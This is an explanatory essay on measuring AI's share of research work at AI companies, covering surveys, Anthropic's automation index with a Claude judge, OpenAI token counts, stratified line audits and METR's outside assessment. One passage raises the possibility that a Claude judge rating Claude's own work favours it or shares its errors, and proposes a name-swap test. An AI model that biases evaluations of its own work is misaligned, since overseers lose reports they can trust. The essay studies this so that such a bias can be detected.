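Suppose the invented repository has five researchers, who answer the question "What percentage of this month's work did AI do?" with 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. The median is 80% and the mean is 77%. The agent drafted 80% of the lines that month, so the survey seems to confirm the line count.

If the researchers were thinking of effort, the agreement is a coincidence. The one who said 50% may have spent half the month choosing designs and reading results, while the one who said 95% may have been thinking only of code. If the agent wrote 95% of the lines the next month but people spent as long as before on planning and checking, the answers about effort might not change.

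An average over people also differs from an average over work. If the researcher who said 50% was responsible for 4,000 of the 10,000 lines, and the others for 1,500 each, weighting the answers by lines gives:

0.40 × 50% + 0.15 × (70% + 80% + 90% + 95%) ≈ 70%

One missing answer can change the result nearly as much. Without the researcher who said 50%, the median rises to 85% and the mean to about 84%. If the five were a random sample from a large staff, the 95% margin of error on the mean would be about 22 percentage points in either direction. That margin would include only sampling error, so any error from a shared misunderstanding of the question would be additional.

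### Asking about one task at a time

Researchers can remember one recent task more easily than a month of work. A company can also ask about each quantity separately, so that researchers don't have to decide what "the work" means.

| Quantity | Possible question about a single task |
|---|---|
| Use | Did you use any AI tool, even to ask one question? |
| AI share of code | What percentage of the final lines did AI draft, including lines you then edited? |
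| Direction | Who first proposed the design you used: you, a colleague or an AI tool? |
| Checking | What percentage of the AI-drafted lines did you accept without reading them? |
| Gain | How many hours did this take you, and how many would it have taken without AI? |
| Additional work | Without AI, would anyone have done this task within three months? |

People should be able to enter any percentage or say they don't know. METR recommends open-ended percentages or more finely spaced options, neutral wording and larger samples. The survey should also be short, since many people who took METR's survey complained of fatigue.

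Who to ask depends on what is being estimated. METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers about gains in value, because they may judge more objectively than the person doing the work. Redwood Research would rather hear from employees who understand the different definitions than from an unbiased sample. Both suggestions make sense for estimating a productivity gain, but not for estimating the share of the work AI did. A manager usually hasn't seen the prompts, and the employees who have thought most about AI probably use it differently from their colleagues. The person who did the task is better placed to estimate that share, even though a colleague might rate the same task differently.

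Researchers can record their answers in a diary while they still remember the work. For the transcript study, several METR staff reported at the end of the day, or the next morning, how many times faster they had finished that day's Claude Code tasks than they would have without it. METR compared their answers with estimates that a language model made from the transcripts. Every self-estimate was lower than the model's. The model tended to overestimate how long people would need, so this doesn't show that the staff were right, but it does show that self-reports aren't always the highest estimate. Even with a diary, people still have to imagine how long a task would have taken without AI.

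The alternative is to sample tasks, which takes less of each person's time. The company lists everything that people and agents worked on, including abandoned experiments and analyses that never reached a pull request. It draws tasks at random every day and asks the person responsible about them within a day or so. If staff chose the tasks themselves, they might pick the ones where the agent did something impressive.

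The answers then need weights. Suppose the sample contains a ten-minute script that AI wrote entirely, a two-hour filter of which it did 80%, and a six-hour diagnosis of which it did 20%. A simple average gives an AI share of 67%, while weighting by the time each task took gives 36%. Neither method is always right, but a company that samples tasks and reports a share of working time has to weight by time.

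Where tool logs exist, the company can compare them with what researchers said about the same tasks. If researchers say on average that AI drafted 85% of the lines and complete logs show 75%, their estimates for those tasks were ten points too high on average. The company can't assume the same error for a whiteboard discussion or an unlogged chat.

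## Having a model rate how far AI led each task

A company can have a language model read the records of its researchers' work and rate how far AI carried out each task, instead of relying on the researchers' memories. Anthropic's figure of 26% comes from such ratings. The method can cover thousands of tasks, including many that never lead to merged code. It requires a list of tasks, a rating scale, and some reason to trust the model's ratings.

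### Epoch AI's task list and scale

Anthropic uses a scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 US occupations and their tasks. Economists use it to estimate which jobs AI might change, but it is too coarse for AI research. For example, the first task listed under the closest occupation is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which describes almost everything an AI engineer does.

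Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of over sixty tasks, based on earlier studies and brainstorming. The tasks fall into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. "Running" covers monitoring experiments and keeping computing clusters working and deployed models available to users.

Epoch AI split a task when AI seemed likely to take over two parts of it at very different times. It also tried to divide tasks more finely when they required research taste, because people disagree about how well AI does them. A simple percentage of the tasks on the list would therefore give extra weight to research taste.

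Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5.

| Level | Label | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | People do everything |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy, for example for looking things up, but people work as before |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
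| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Levels 3 and 4 differ in how much of the task AI does and how closely a human directs it. At level 3, AI does "large chunks under close human direction". At level 4, it completes "most of the task end to end from a high-level ask". A task can meet one part of the level 4 definition and fail another. If an agent writes every line of a filter for duplicate documents but the researcher decides each step, the task is at level 3. If the researcher types a one-sentence request and the agent does everything except the analysis, and the analysis is half the work, the request fits level 4 but the amount of work may not.

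A task can be rated level 4 even if researchers corrected the agent, so AI could have led many of the OpenAI tasks in which researchers intervened. A level 4 rating therefore doesn't mean that AI can do the task without help.

Epoch AI rated its own list this way but calls the ratings "quite subjective" and hopes others will find better ways to make them.

### How Anthropic builds its index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index applies Epoch AI's scale to a much larger list of tasks from the company's own work. Each week in July 2026, Anthropic sampled 20% of the relevant staff. A Claude agent read Slack messages and internal documents to find out what they had been working on, which produced about 15,000 tasks.

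Anthropic then grouped the tasks into 542 categories and froze the list so that changes to the categories wouldn't affect the index. The categories include both broad headings and specific kinds of work. IT之家 reports that 378 of them are at the most detailed level, or about one for every 40 tasks sampled.

To produce the ratings, Claude investigated how the company carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved. A separate Claude acted as judge and assigned the levels.

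The August figure of 26% is the share of the work the judge put at level 4. More than 90% was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so roughly 65% was at level 3 and less than 10% was at the lower levels.

The way Anthropic collected the tasks may partly explain why none were fully autonomous. The sample started from members of staff, and tasks with little or no human involvement are the least likely to appear in anyone's messages. If an agent checks a cluster every night and fixes the problems it finds, nobody may mention it. The search may also miss small uses of AI, such as a question to a chatbot, which would make some ratings too low.

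Grouping could also hide variation. Suppose AI led 12 of the 40 tasks in a category and collaborated on the other 28. If the judge gives the whole category a single level, that level will probably be 3, and the 12 tasks that AI led won't count towards the share at level 4. Smaller categories would reduce this problem, but each would have less evidence.

### Why the same ratings give 25% or 90%

Suppose a team has 20 tasks, and the judge puts 5 at level 4, 13 at level 3 and 2 at level 2. By these ratings, AI led 5 tasks (25%) and at least collaborated on 18 (90%). A company could truthfully publish either figure as the share of its research that involves AI in a major way.

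Most news reports used the lower figure for Anthropic. Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and IT之家 both put it in their headlines. It is the better choice for readers who want to know how much AI does without close direction, but they can easily misread "leads" without its definition beside it. They could reasonably assume that an AI that leads research also chooses what to study, whereas the scale only requires it to do most of a requested task.

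The cut-off also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Suppose that AI did 45% of the work on each of ten similar tasks in February and 55% in August, always from a high-level request. If "most" means more than half, the share of tasks that AI led would rise from zero to 100%, although AI's part in each task grew by only ten percentage points. Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could likewise include many tasks that were already close to the cut-off. The share at level 3 or above can instead understate improvement, because it is already over 90% and has little room to rise.

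A company can avoid most of this by publishing the share of tasks at every level. As in a survey, it should also state whether it weights the tasks by time.

### What the agreement figures show

Anthropic compared the model's ratings with those of its staff. The model and a staff member chose the same level 59% of the time, while two staff members did so 35% of the time. The model and staff were within one level of each other in 97% of cases.

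Anthropic found that the model agreed with a person on 59% of tasks, while two people agreed with each other on 35%. This gap would be expected if people's ratings are noisier than the model's. Suppose each person gives the right level 59% of the time, and two people never choose the same wrong level. Two people then agree on 0.59 × 0.59 = 35% of tasks, and a judge that is always right agrees with a person on 59%. Anthropic's figures are therefore compatible with a perfect judge.

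The agreement figures are equally compatible with a judge that is often wrong. Replacing "the right level" with "the level most people would give" doesn't change the arithmetic in the calculation. A judge that always gave the popular answer would agree with staff 59% of the time even if that answer were too high for half the tasks. Agreement is evidence that the ratings are consistent, which is necessary for a useful index, but raters can consistently make the same mistake.

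The 97% is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than it appears, because a judge that gave every task a 3 without reading the records would be within one level of any rating from 2 to 4. If the staff ratings had been distributed like the published August results, such a judge would have scored over 90% on the same test. It would also have matched about 65% of the ratings exactly, more than the real judge did.

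The staff ratings probably didn't follow that pattern. Two people who picked levels at random, choosing 3 for 65% of tasks and 4 for 26%, would agree about half the time, and Anthropic's staff agreed less often than that. Either the tasks in the check weren't typical of August's work, or staff spread their ratings more widely than the judge did. In the second case, an index based on staff ratings might have differed noticeably from 26%.

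The direction of the disagreements also matters, because a difference of one level can move a task into or out of the headline figure. Differences of exactly one level made up 38% of the comparisons (97% − 59%). If the check covered 100 tasks, and the judge put 26 of them at level 4 and 65 at level 3, the published agreement rates would fit a share of AI-led tasks, by staff ratings, as low as zero or as high as 64%. The share would be zero if staff gave a 3 to all 26 tasks that the judge thought AI had led. It would be 64% if staff agreed with the judge on those 26 and gave a 4 to 38 of the tasks it put at level 3.

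Neither extreme is likely, but the agreement rates alone can't rule them out. A table showing how many tasks received each combination of staff and judge ratings would settle the question. If staff gave a 4 to about as many tasks as the judge did, the individual disagreements would barely change the total.

### Errors at the boundary

Even if the judge is equally likely to make a mistake in either direction, its mistakes don't cancel out when one level has many more tasks than the other. Suppose that 26 of 100 tasks are truly at level 4 and 65 at level 3, and that the judge puts one in ten of each on the wrong side of the boundary. It moves 2.6 tasks down and 6.5 up:

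Measured share at level 4 = 26 − 2.6 + 6.5 = 29.9%

| Level 4 tasks rated 3 | Level 3 tasks rated 4 | Measured share at level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 29.9% |
| 2 in 10 | 2 in 10 | 33.8% |
| 1 in 10 | None | 23.4% |
| None | 1 in 10 | 32.5% |

The calculation also works in reverse, like the correction for detectors. If a judge with these one-in-ten error rates rated 26% of tasks at level 4, and 91% of tasks were truly at level 3 or 4, the true share at level 4 would be about 21%.

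The February figure is somewhat reassuring. If half of the company's tasks had been at level 3 that month and the judge had wrongly moved one in ten of them up, the index would have shown at least 5% of tasks at level 4, but it showed less than 1%. In February, then, either the judge rarely made this mistake or few tasks were at level 3. The error rate could have risen since, because tasks that AI nearly leads are harder to classify than tasks where it clearly needs close direction.

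The same errors can make progress look slower than it is. If 65 tasks were later at level 4 and 26 at level 3, the measured share at level 4 would be 65 − 6.5 + 2.6 = 61.1%. The true share would have risen by 39 points, but the measured share by only about 31. Even with a steady error rate, the measured trend would therefore have the right direction but understate the size of the change.

### Mistakes that the raters share

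Claude collects the evidence for the index and rates it, and the work being rated is Claude's own. Using a separate copy of Claude as the judge guards against some mistakes, such as a model defending a conclusion it has already reached, but it protects less against mistakes that both copies tend to make.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which discusses using AI to do safety research, warns that the outputs of AI systems may be more correlated than those of people because the systems share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training processes. If one copy of Claude mistakes a polished summary for evidence of good judgement, another copy may well do the same. Running the judge ten times would then produce ten matching ratings without adding any information.

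Missing records cause a different kind of shared error. If a researcher designs an experiment at a whiteboard and an agent later posts a summary of it in Slack, the first Claude finds only the summary, and the judge gives the task a 4. A colleague who reads the same summary also gives it a 4. The raters agree, but the task should probably be a 3 because the researcher made the main decisions.

A rater from outside the company would help with only some of this. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the measurements, lists two requirements for checking the index from outside: a method that companies share, and verification of the judge by a third party or another company's model. Another company's model should be less likely to favour Claude's work. But models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes, and this tendency grows as they improve.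 No model can rate a decision that nobody recorded.

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor these metrics. With access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams, they could interview the people who did the work instead of just rerunning the judge on the same documents.

Telemetry gave Anthropic a stronger check on the labels in its study of Claude Code sessions, but it doesn't record who led a task, so a company would have to create its own comparison for that rating. It could ask some researchers to record each decision and who made it as they work, then have independent raters assign levels from these diaries. The judge would rate the same tasks from the ordinary records alone. Any difference between the two sets of ratings would include the effect of missing records, which the agreement rates can't measure.

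The company could also test the judge for favouritism by swapping the names of the person and the agent in a task's record and asking for a new rating. If the original rating was a 4 because the agent did most of the work, it should fall sharply when the record credits that work to the person. If the rating stays at 4, the judge is basing it on something other than who did the work.

### What OpenAI measured with the same list

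OpenAI used Epoch AI's task list to sort its agents' tokens by activity, not to rate who led the work. According to OpenAI, code for research and infrastructure dominated in January 2026. By August, the agents were doing more in every category, notably technical help and monitoring runs.

These results show what people use agents for, but not how much of each kind of work the agents did, because the total includes only agents' tokens and not the work people did themselves. If agents produced 30% of their tokens while monitoring runs, they could have done nearly all of the company's monitoring or a small part of it.

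The number of tokens can also change without any change in who leads. Suppose an agent checks a training run once an hour and reports to a researcher, who decides what to do. If the researcher tells it to check every minute, it may produce 60 times as many tokens, but the researcher still makes every decision, so the task stays at the same level.

OpenAI has other evidence that agents are replacing people as a source of technical help. Fewer people post in one of its main internal support channels, and as far as it knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel staffed by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is more informative than the token data alone because it shows that people are asking each other for help less often. Some of the decline could have other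 causes, such as more reliable infrastructure.

OpenAI's token counts and Anthropic's levels would be more useful together. A company could use token counts to find the categories where agents are most active, then rate how far AI led a sample of tasks from each. Without the ratings, OpenAI's results can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%, even though both companies drew on the same work by Epoch AI.

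### When the work changes but the list doesn't

A frozen list makes months easier to compare. If Anthropic drew up a new list every month, the index could rise simply because staff had started more of the tasks that AI does well. But a frozen list gradually stops describing the company's work.

AI causes some of the change in what work a company does, because staff use it for work they wouldn't otherwise have done, as in Anthropic's 2025 survey. A commenter on Redwood Research's post about the fourfold productivity claim objected to measuring the fraction of work done by AI for this reason. The objection is too strong if the aim is to follow a fixed set of tasks, but it is a good reason not to treat the result as AI's share of everything the company now does.

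Suppose AI led 5 of a team's 20 kinds of task in July (25%) and 12 of the same 20 in December (60%). By December the team also had 10 new kinds of task. If these mostly involved checking agents' work and AI led only 1 of them, its share of the current list would be 13 out of 30 (43%). If they were mostly dashboards and reports that nobody had time for before, and AI led 9, its share would be 21 out of 30 (70%). The frozen list gives 60% in both cases.

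Old tasks can also disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise key findings, which AI systems may not need to do if they can communicate with each other in other ways. It also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, so a task list based on people's current work would miss what mattered most.

Updating the weights creates another difficulty because it changes what the result measures. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Suppose some tasks take people 40 of every 100 working hours until AI takes the lead on them, leaving people with 5 hours of checking, while the other tasks still take 60 hours. If the company weights tasks by the time people now spend on them, the AI-led tasks account for 5 of 65 hours, or 8%, which is their share of people's current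 working time. With the old weights they account for 40%, which is the share of the original work that AI has taken over.

A company can update its task list and still track the trend by rating the tasks on both lists for the same month. If the old list gives 60% for December and the new one gives 43%, the 17-point gap comes from the change of list, so the company should compare January's result on the new list with the 43%.

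## Combining the records into a figure with stated error

The records of the invented month give eight percentages for AI's part in the work.

| Figure | What it measures | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Commits with an AI co-author tag | Misses 25 untagged commits that contain AI-written lines |
| 65% | Lines in tagged commits | Misses 2,000 AI-written lines and includes 500 others |
| 63% | Lines that exactly match the tool's logs | Misses the unlogged chat and all edited lines |
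| 72% | Lines that differ from a logged line by less than 20% | Misses the unlogged chat and heavily edited lines |
| 80% | Lines that AI drafted | None, but only because the example assumes their origin is known |
| 90% | Runs that the agent launched | Runs started through a researcher's account may look like the researcher's |
| 80% | Median estimate of five researchers | They may have had different quantities in mind |
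| 25% | Tasks that AI led | Wrong ratings at the boundary between levels 3 and 4 |

The gap between 65% and 80% is measurement error, since a count of lines in tagged commits is meant to find the lines AI wrote. The gap between 63% and 80% is only partly error. Ten of the 17 points are edited lines, which exact matching isn't meant to find, and the other seven are lines from the unlogged chat. The 60% figure for tagged commits should be compared with the 85% of commits that contain AI-written lines, so it is 25 points too low.

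The figures for lines, runs and tasks could all be exactly right and still differ widely. An agent can write 80% of the code, launch 90% of the runs and lead a quarter of the tasks in the same month, and better logs wouldn't bring those numbers closer together.

Averaging all eight figures gives 67%, which isn't a share of any one quantity. If the company had never rated its tasks, the average would be 73%, even though the work was the same. Averaging only the three imperfect line counts doesn't help either, because all three are too low.

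### Joining the records

A company that wants one figure should write down its rule and denominator before it looks at the results. Otherwise it can choose whichever of 70%, 80% and 87% suits it. Here the rule credits AI with every line it drafted, including lines that people later edited, and the denominator is all 10,000 lines added to the repository.

The next step is to list, for each commit, its tag, the lines that match the tool logs, and any experiment runs that used that version of the code. The runs don't count toward a share of lines, but their records can help a reviewer find the session in which someone wrote the code. If a team squashes its pull requests, the company needs the original commits, because the logs may refer to them. Runs of uncommitted code need a separate list with its own total.

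Suppose the join, using the 20% limit for matches, gives these four groups. The company knows the numbers in the second column but not those in the third.

| Records for the line | Lines | Lines AI drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Tag and log match | 5,700 | 5,700 |
| Tag only | 800 | 300 |
| Log match only | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Neither | 2,000 | 500 |

The 2,000 lines with neither record belong in an "unknown" category. Counting them as human would miss the 500 that AI drafted. Horikawa and colleagues give the same advice about public repositories, where a "human" label means only that nobody recognised any evidence of an agent. Surveys need an unknown category too, as METR (2026) pointed out when Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no".

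### Auditing 400 lines

The company then checks a random sample of lines, drawn separately from groups with different records (stratified sampling) so that it includes enough of the doubtful ones. Two people independently work out who drafted each line, using session transcripts, review comments and, if necessary, the developer's memory. They shouldn't see the line's tag, since it could sway them. If they disagree and a third person can't settle it, the line stays unknown.

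The simplest version uses two groups, the 6,500 lines in tagged commits and the 3,500 in untagged ones. Suppose the reviewers check 200 lines from each and find that AI drafted 184 of the tagged lines (92%) and 114 of the untagged ones (57%). Then:

AI-written lines = 0.92 × 6,500 + 0.57 × 3,500 = 5,980 + 1,995 = 7,975

That is about 80% of the 10,000 lines, very close to the true 8,000. Without the weights, the estimate would be 74.5% (298 of the 400 sampled lines), which is too low because untagged lines make up half the sample but only 35% of the code. Horikawa and colleagues had to make a similar adjustment when they tested language models on equal numbers of agent and human commits, because agents made only 5.9% of the commits in their full test data.

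With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates, the standard error is:

√(0.65² × p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ 200 + 0.35² × p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ 200) ≈ 1.75 percentage points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 83%. A sample of 400 lines drawn without regard to tags would have a margin of 3.9 points. Sampling 100 lines from each of the four groups would reduce the margin to about 2.5 points, even if 2% of the log matches were wrong.

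In a repository this small, 400 random lines would come from nearly all of the 100 commits, so the reviewers might as well check everything. A sample saves work at a company with thousands of commits a month. Even there, reviewers will be tempted to draw a few commits and check many lines in each, because one transcript can explain a whole commit. This makes the estimate much less precise, since lines in the same commit often have the same author. The variance rises by a factor of:

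1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of lines checked per commit, and ρ is how similar their authorship is, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 0.5, checking 20 lines in each of 20 commits multiplies the variance by 10.5 and the margin of error by 3.2, which raises the margin from 3.4 points to about 11. The 400 lines then give about as much information as 38 independent lines. Horikawa and colleagues handled the same problem by computing their confidence intervals from 1,000 resamples of whole repositories.

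Reviewers won't be able to tell who drafted some of the lines. Suppose that, of the 200 untagged lines, they find 114 that AI drafted and 66 that it didn't, and can't decide on the other 20. AI's share of the untagged lines is then between 57% and 67%, which puts AI's total share between 80% and 83%. Adding sampling error widens this range to between 76% and 87%. Dropping the 20 undecided lines would give a single estimate of 82%, but this assumes that AI drafted the same proportion of them as of the other 180.

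The interval also doesn't account for the reviewers' mistakes. If someone pasted code from a chatbot and both reviewers think the person typed it, a larger sample will only make the company more confident in a wrong answer.

### When nobody can check the untagged lines

Transcripts may exist only for tagged commits. The company can still put limits on the total by supposing that AI wrote none of the untagged lines, then that it wrote all of them:

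Lowest = 5,980 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 60%

Highest = (5,980 + 3,500) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 95%

These worst-case bounds are 35 points apart because 35% of the lines are unaudited. Sampling error in the 92% widens them only slightly, to 57% and 97%, so checking more tagged lines would barely narrow them.

Other records can narrow the range. If the company trusts the 1,500 log matches among the untagged lines, the lower bound rises to 75%. If it can also show that a code generator produced 500 of the remaining lines, the upper bound falls to 90%. A company that can't audit a third of its code can honestly report a range of 75% to 90%, though it is less impressive than a single number.

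### Keeping months comparable

Monthly audits keep changes in tagging from distorting the trend. When the company fixed its settings so that every commit with AI-written code got a tag, the share of lines in tagged commits rose from 65% to 95%. A new audit would show that AI drafted about 84% of the 9,500 lines now in tagged commits and none of the other 500, so the estimate would still be 80%.

The company can't reuse the old rates. Applying 92% and 57% to the new groups gives 8,740 + 285 = 9,025 lines, or 90%. This matters because defaults can change quickly. Horikawa and colleagues note that Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases.

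If the company adopts a tool that keeps no logs, AI-written lines move from "AI" to "unknown". If AI's share falls from 80% to 70% while the unknown share rises from 5% to 20%, the company may have lost records rather than returned to writing code by hand. It should therefore publish both shares every month. If it changes its rule for matching lines, it should apply the old and new rules together for a month, as with a new task list, and mark the break on the chart. Keeping the raw logs would also let it recalculate earlier months.

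Small changes between months usually mean little. If two monthly figures each have a margin of 3.4 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 4.9, so a rise from 80% to 83% could easily be chance. Reducing the margin on the difference to one point would take about 9,400 independently sampled lines a month, and few companies would think the extra precision worth the cost.

A baseline can also change, so a pace that doubles the old baseline may not double the new one. Anthropic's threshold for automated research used to refer to the rate of progress in 2018–2024. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in force since July 2026 as twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold among the policy changes.

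### What happens when staff have a target

If managers want 90% of commits to carry an AI tag, developers can ask an agent to commit code they typed themselves. This raises the tag count but lowers the proportion of tagged lines that AI wrote. An audit will measure that lower proportion, so the corrected AI share should stay about the same.

An audit can't undo a change in the work itself. Suppose managers instead want AI to write 90% of lines, and the team is at 8,000 out of 10,000. It can reach the target by having an agent write another 10,000 lines of unnecessary tests:

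(8,000 + 10,000) ÷ (10,000 + 10,000) = 90%

All of those lines are AI-written, and people typed exactly as much as before. Publishing the number of lines as well as the percentage would at least show that the codebase had grown twice as fast. A limit on AI use would distort the records in the other direction, because developers would have a reason to remove tags or paste code from an unlogged chat.

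The safest course is to keep the figure out of performance reviews. A company can also compare it with measures that extra code doesn't raise. Chan and colleagues consider researcher headcount, the distribution of computing power and capital's share of spending relatively easy to track. They also recommend tracking how researchers spend their time, though this data takes more effort to collect. If the AI share rises by ten points in the month after managers announce a target and none of these measures changes, the target is a likely explanation.

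### What to publish with the percentage

| What to state | Entry for the invented month |
|---|---|
| Rule for credit | AI drafted the line, even if a person later edited it |
| Denominator | All 10,000 lines added to the repository, including output from formatters and code generators |
| Work left out | Scripts that nobody committed |
| Records and coverage | Co-author tags and session transcripts; the chat window kept no logs |
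| Estimate | 80%, with a 95% interval of 76% to 83% |
| Sample | 200 of the 6,500 lines in tagged commits (AI drafted 92%) and 200 of the 3,500 in untagged ones (AI drafted 57%), with two reviewers for each line |
| Unknown | None of the 400 sampled lines |
| Changes since last month | None in the tools, defaults or matching rules |
| Targets | No team has one for AI use |
| Who drew the sample | The company |

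A reader could redo the calculation from this table. Most published claims are far less specific. Anthropic's May figure of "more than 80%" of merged code gives a lower limit but no upper one. In August, the company said in its risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That wording doesn't show whether the share had risen or fallen since May.

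### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Readers of a company's own audit have to trust the company. An outside evaluator can reduce that need for trust, and METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a useful test of how much.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR passage listing training metrics, computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as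 Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

METR's main published estimate uses benchmark scores instead of shares of code. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. Models that Anthropic never released were dated by when they became available to most employees. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

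That interval, like the one for 400 lines of code, covers only one source of error, in this case the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty moves the estimate to anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including other developers' models gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Most of the team settled on about twice the earlier pace, and said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

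Measuring the pace removes the need to decide who wrote each line, but METR still had to estimate how much of the acceleration AI caused. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. The interviews were less decisive, with one researcher saying people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is therefore a judgement, and Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, says Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

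The 80% is a share of the increase, so it isn't comparable with a share of code. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. On that simple reading, AI accounts for 0.8 ÷ 2 = 40% of the current pace.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much larger number, putting their personal speed-up from the company's strongest internal model at about 12 times on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra argues that the poll and the doubling could both be right. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace may require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power matter equally for finding those improvements, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find,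 so Cotra guesses about ten. The agreement with the poll is weak confirmation, because slightly different assumptions would give quite different answers.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, said the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and added that the company might plausibly exceed two overall. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Outsiders couldn't have known from the public version how close the company was to a factor of two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

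Readers of METR's own assessment are in a similar position. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it withheld most of the key evidence, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR said this left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

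The amount a company redacts is a poor guide to how thorough a review was. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, but made no redactions. METR's assessment of the pace of research drew on far more evidence, most of which readers can't see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, handled this better by stating that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

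An AI share should be easier to verify in public than the pace of research. The evaluator would need private access to code and transcripts, but the published result would be group sizes, sample sizes and rates, which give competitors little help. The evaluator would have to draw the sample and count as unknown any line the company refused to show. If the company withheld 10% of the lines in each group, the range would widen by ten percentage points, so refusing would make the figure less precise rather than make it look better.

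The audit would also be feasible. If two reviewers each spent half an hour per line, auditing 400 lines would take 400 hours, or ten 40-hour person-weeks, compared with about 27 person-weeks for METR's assessment. The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed could do this. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators' interpretation of the transcripts, but they could check the rest of the calculation.
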